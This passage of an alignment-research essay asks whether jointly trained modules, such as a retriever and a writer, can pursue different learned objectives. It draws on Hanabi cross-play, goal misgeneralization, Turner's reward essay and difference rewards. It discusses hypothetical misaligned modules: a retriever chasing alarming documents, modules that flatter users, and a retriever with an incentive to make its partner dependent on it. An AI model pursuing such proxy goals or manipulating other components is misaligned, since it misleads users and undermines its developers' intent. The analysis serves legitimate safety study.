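The modules with the flexible counter hardly did the jobs they were named for, yet they gave nearly as many correct answers as the undivided network. In one example, "find" missed a dog because it had taken over part of the filter's work, but the final answer was still right. The flexible counter also had access to the contents of the photographs, so it could learn to find the dogs itself, and training would then do little to correct "find".

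In the most faithful version, the counter had no access to those contents. The researchers also trained "find" and "filter" directly on another set of questions and hid words that a module didn't need for its step. These measures lowered accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points. In a similar system for questions about written passages, training some modules directly made the modules more faithful and slightly improved the answers.

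It is less clear that faithful modules cope better with new conditions. On photographs, the least faithful system tended to do best on unfamiliar kinds of program. But on written passages, training the modules directly raised a system's score from 32.3 to 78.3 when it was trained on questions about maximums and "greater than" and tested on minimums and "less than". An auditor who finds a module doing the wrong job can therefore conclude that the module's name is misleading, but not that the whole system is fragile.

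The idle solver that Zhang and colleagues found is a more recent case. In both studies, parts of the system departed from their intended functions, but this doesn't establish that they had different objectives. A "find" module that marks only black dogs, for example, may have no objective.

### Playing with strangers

Cross-play applies the swap from the number example to trained systems. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. They share a limited supply of hints about colour or rank and try to play each colour's cards in order. The highest possible score is 25.

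In a typical experiment, an agent learns by self-play, controlling both players during training. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, used four methods to train agents to play the card game Hanabi. They trained 12 agents with each method, varying the random starting point and the network's design, then compared each agent's score when playing with itself and with the other agents from the same method. All four methods build on the Simplified Action Decoder (SAD), at the time the best reinforcement-learning method for Hanabi. Some agents also learned to predict whether a card was safe to play or discard.

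| Training method | Score with training partner | Score with strangers |
|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with the extra task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The SAD agents played almost perfectly with their training partners but very poorly with unfamiliar ones. In one such pair, an agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play the second card.

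Other-play, which Hu and colleagues introduced, prevents such conventions. Self-play maximises J(π₁, π₂), the expected score when the players use policies π₁ and π₂. Other-play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over random relabellings φ that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping red and blue. An agent can't rely on red meaning "discard" if its partner may see red as blue.

A simpler game shows the drawback. Two players each pull one of ten levers and score nothing unless they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. Self-play partners settle on a 1-point lever, but partners from separate runs have a one in nine chance of matching if each picked one of the nine at random. Agents trained with other-play choose the 0.9 lever because it is the only one that strangers can both identify.

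The results with other-play suggest that much of the fall from 23.97 to 2.52 came from arbitrary conventions. Other-play barely changed the agents' scores with their training partners but removed about 60% of the gap between those scores and their scores with strangers. The fall therefore does not show that the competence belonged to the team and not to either player, because the agents' ability to play Hanabi well did not depend on the particular conventions they had adopted.

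Having some shared convention does contribute to the score, though. Off-belief learning trains an agent, at its first level, to read its partner's past moves only for their literal content. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) reports that in three-player Hanabi, such agents scored 20.52 with their training partners and 20.41 with strangers, while other-play agents scored 23.98 with their training partners and 17.36 with strangers. The off-belief agents did almost as well with strangers as with their training partners, but with training partners they scored about 3.5 points lower than the other-play agents. The two methods differ in other ways, so conventions may not explain the whole difference.

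In *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, Fukushima and Puphal (2026) measure reliance on conventions separately from the score. For every card played, they calculate the chance of failure from the hints and the visible cards alone, then subtract the actual failure rate. This "convention gap" was 1.57 percentage points for agents at the first level of off-belief learning and 21.68 at the fifth, where agents may read much more into a move. It was 26.16 for human players, even though they scored lower on average than the fifth-level agents (18.52 against 24.16). The gap doesn't reflect conventions alone, because a partner who simply hints at playable cards also produces one.

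The human players came from an online community that publishes and teaches its conventions. Newcomers can learn these conventions without training alongside their future partners, so a convention needn't belong to a particular team. The cross-play results are therefore better evidence that the agents needed shared conventions than that they had merged into one player. Similarly, in the number example, b can take any value as long as both modules use the same one.

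Removing a code can also be difficult. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped agents from playing cards in one situation where they relied heavily on conventions, the score hardly fell, because part of the meaning moved to other situations. Blocking several situations together lowered the score by 1.84 points, while the effects of blocking each one separately added up to 0.77. An auditor who blocks one suspicious signal between modules may therefore underestimate how much the modules depend on signals.

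Agents can also coordinate poorly with unfamiliar partners without having been jointly trained. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) gave language models written rules for a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and can use a light to signal to the other, who guesses the animal. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. The first player can also give up 5 points to reveal the animal, which guarantees a total of 5. Gemini 3 Pro consistently turned the light on for a cat, which worked well with another copy of itself. In one game, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 interpreted the light in opposite ways, and each argued that its own interpretation was the natural one. When different models played together, scores fell well below the guaranteed 5.

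So a gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners can come from shared habits as well as from shared training in the game. But even identical models didn't reliably agree. When the researchers told GPT-5.2 that its partner was a copy of itself, it revealed the animal in only about 5% of cases, down from about 75%. In the other cases it always turned the light on, whichever animal it saw, so the signal carried no information.

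To run such a test on a retriever and a writer, an auditor needs to pair each with modules it wasn't trained with. The easiest to obtain are modules from another run of the same code. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) examined whether such partners are different enough. They trained other-play agents for the cooperative game Yokai using 11 versions of the code. The average score was 4.89 when partners came from the same version and 4.85 when they came from different ones, so changing the code had no clear effect. They tested only one game and one training method, and neither resembles the task or training of a retriever and a writer.

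### Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal

Hanabi agents that misread each other's hints presumably still play for the same score. A module could instead keep its skills in new conditions but use them for something its developer didn't intend, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. In Langosco and colleagues' definition, as *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) summarizes it, a policy that earned a high reward in training earns a low one in a new environment but still acts capably. It appears to pursue a goal G′, called its behavioural objective, instead of the intended goal G.

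A module can learn to pursue a proxy that correlates with the intended goal in training but not afterwards. Suppose the newest documents in the training collection were nearly always the most accurate. A retriever that favours new documents would get the same ratings as one that favours accurate ones. If many unreliable articles are later added to the collection, the retriever might still be very good at finding the newest documents but return unreliable ones.

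*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes competently pursuing the wrong goal from ordinary incompetence, using the example of a planner with two parts. A transition model predicts the result of each action, and a reward model scores those results. A better transition model makes the planner more competent, but if the reward model is biased, the planner becomes more competent at reaching the wrong goal. Upgrading one module can therefore make the whole system worse, even though that module works as intended.

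*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that more varied training can help, because it gives the policy more chances to learn to tell the goal from its proxies. Another approach is to train the policy to minimize regret, which is the difference between the best reward available in an environment and the reward the policy earns there. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximizes the average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. In grid-world tests, regret-based methods were more robust, though they did not always find the policy the theory prescribes.

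Both remedies act on the behaviour of the whole system, so they may not determine each module's objective. The pair of modules that adds and subtracts b returns the right answer for every x, so its regret is zero in every environment where they stay together. Using more varied inputs or focusing on the worst case would not distinguish b = 3 from b = 0.

### Whether the reward becomes the goal

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues against expecting training to make an agent pursue reward itself. In his account, the learning algorithm uses reward to strengthen whatever computations came before it. For example, an agent rewarded for putting rubbish in a bin becomes more likely to recognise rubbish and pick it up, whether or not it has any concept of reward. If he is right, modules trained on a common reward may still have different objectives.

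Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses reward over finishing the task when it can't have both. Selecting for high reward doesn't single out such agents, because it selects equally for anything that goes along with reward. For example, if the target in a maze is always the only red object, agents that head for red objects earn as much as agents that head for the target.

Training on one rating could therefore strengthen different tendencies in the retriever and the writer. The retriever might learn to favour new documents and the writer to produce confident prose, because both were associated with high ratings. The two modules would then have different learned objectives, neither of which would be high ratings, even though every update to both modules came from the same rating.

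Turner limited his argument to policy-gradient methods that don't use a model of the environment. He has since accepted that language models need separate treatment. They have already learned about reward from text when reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about it. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports a broader objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a wide range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. If he is right about the algorithm that trained a particular pair of modules, a shared reward would be much stronger evidence of a shared objective.

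The disagreement is partly about whether "target" refers to the training process or the finished product. *Two notions of a goal*, another forum essay, distinguishes these as optimization during learning and optimization in action. The algorithm that adjusts the retriever and the writer optimizes for the rating, but the frozen modules may optimize for something else.

### Objectives that cancel

The number example also applies to objectives. Suppose users of a medical system give the highest ratings to answers that state a risk correctly. The retriever searches for the most alarming document, and the writer searches for the most reassuring draft consistent with that document. In the training collection, the most alarming document typically overstates the risk by 3 percentage points, and the writer typically lowers the figure by 3. The answers are correct and get high ratings, so training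 does little to change either module.

Now suppose someone adds sensational articles that overstate the risk by 20 points. The retriever picks them, the writer still subtracts 3, and the answers are 17 points too high. A retriever that always chose documents 3 points too high would not have picked the new articles. Alarm is an objective, and not just an error like b, because the retriever uses new options to get more of it.

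This is only an argument that such a pair is possible. None of the experiments above found jointly trained modules whose learned objectives cancel. There is also reason to expect few such pairs, because the two objectives would have to balance on every question, and any imbalance would produce an error for training to correct. A pair in which both modules favour accuracy needs no such balance, so varied training should tend to favour it. The argument that cancelling pairs are possible is strongest where the training data are narrow.

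A drop in cross-play wouldn't confirm the argument, because mismatched conventions produce the same drop. An auditor would need evidence that the retriever pursues alarm competently:

- It should keep choosing alarming documents when they differ from the accurate ones, including in unfamiliar collections and with several different writers.
- Editing whatever represents alarm inside the retriever should redirect its search without damaging its ability to search.
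- The writer should show the same pattern for reassurance.
- The pair should nevertheless have had a low loss throughout its training conditions.

### Several drives in one network

The arithmetic of b did not depend on the boundary between the modules. In an undivided network, one layer could add 3 and a later layer could subtract it, and tendencies towards alarm and reassurance could offset each other in the same way. So if different objectives can survive under one loss, they can also survive inside a single module. Finding two drives in a composite system would therefore not prove that its modules are separate optimizers.

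Single networks sometimes act as if they had more than one aim. One example is the Sokoban network's preference for short routes, which its route scores left out. Arghal and colleagues gave their language model mazes with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model indifferent between the routes would pick it up at most about half the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching mazes without a key. The researchers regard the key as a distraction rather than a second goal, but these figures don't rule out either description.

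One module may therefore have several objectives, and several modules may share one, so assuming one objective per module is no safer than assuming one per loss. For example, the writer could favour both accuracy and brevity, with the balance depending on the question, while the retriever and the writer could share a preference for flattering the user.

The boundary between modules still matters in practice. Two tendencies within one network usually stay together, because developers rarely transplant layers between networks. But developers may reuse a module elsewhere, for example by putting the alarmed retriever into a legal search tool without the reassuring writer.

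### Different rewards that serve one end

Developers sometimes give modules different objectives deliberately, so that each learns from its own contribution. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a well-known form of this, the difference reward. Let G(r, w) be the rating when the retriever behaves as r and the writer as w. Choose a default behaviour for each, r₀ and w₀, such as returning no documents and pasting the first document as the answer. The rewards are then

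D(retriever) = G(r, w) − G(r₀, w)

D(writer) = G(r, w) − G(r, w₀)

Suppose the pair earns a rating of 4. Without documents, the writer would earn 3 from memory, so the retriever's reward is 4 − 3 = 1. With the default writer, the rating would be 1, so the writer's reward is 4 − 1 = 3. An idle module whose default is to do nothing would earn 0 however well its partner did, whereas the idle solver received full credit for every success.

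The subtracted term in the retriever's reward doesn't depend on what the retriever does, so any change to the retriever alters its reward and the rating by the same amount. The same is true of the writer. Although the two modules have different rewards, their gradients are the same as if they shared one. They therefore pass the gradient test for descending a single function, and on the shared-loss view they would have to count as one optimizer.

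*Optimas* (Wu, Sarthi and colleagues, 2025) learns a local reward model for each component from data instead of deriving local rewards from a formula. To train a component's reward model, it samples two outputs from the component, runs the rest of the system several times with each, and teaches the reward model to give a higher score to the output with the better average result. Each component can then improve mostly against its own reward model, which saves many runs of the whole system.

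The local rewards agree with the global one only approximately. They ranked pairs of outputs correctly 78% of the time on average, ranging from 65% on medical questions to 91% on coding. The local rewards also go out of date, because a change to the writer alters which documents help it. Wu and colleagues therefore keep updating the reward models, and they accept a change to a component only if it improves the global reward on a small set of test cases. Across five tasks, the method beat the best competing method for each task by an average of 11.92%.

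Their guarantee covers only outcomes that no component can improve by changing alone, and it depends on technical assumptions. The earlier payoff table includes such an outcome, in which the retriever and the writer are stuck on summaries.

A local reward can also be narrower than the goal it serves. In the question-answering system, one reward model came to favour short outputs, probably because the global measure penalized unnecessary words. Brevity improved the system in training, but if users later wanted full explanations, a component that had learned brevity as its objective would still favour short outputs.

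A difference reward and the common rating can give a module different objectives even when they produce identical training updates. Suppose the retriever learned to maximize its difference reward and could influence the writer's training. If the writer lost some of its knowledge, its rating without documents might fall from 3 to 1 while the pair's rating stayed at 4. The retriever's reward, which is the gap between those two ratings, would rise from 1 to 3. The retriever would therefore have an incentive to make the writer dependent on it, which the common rating would not give.
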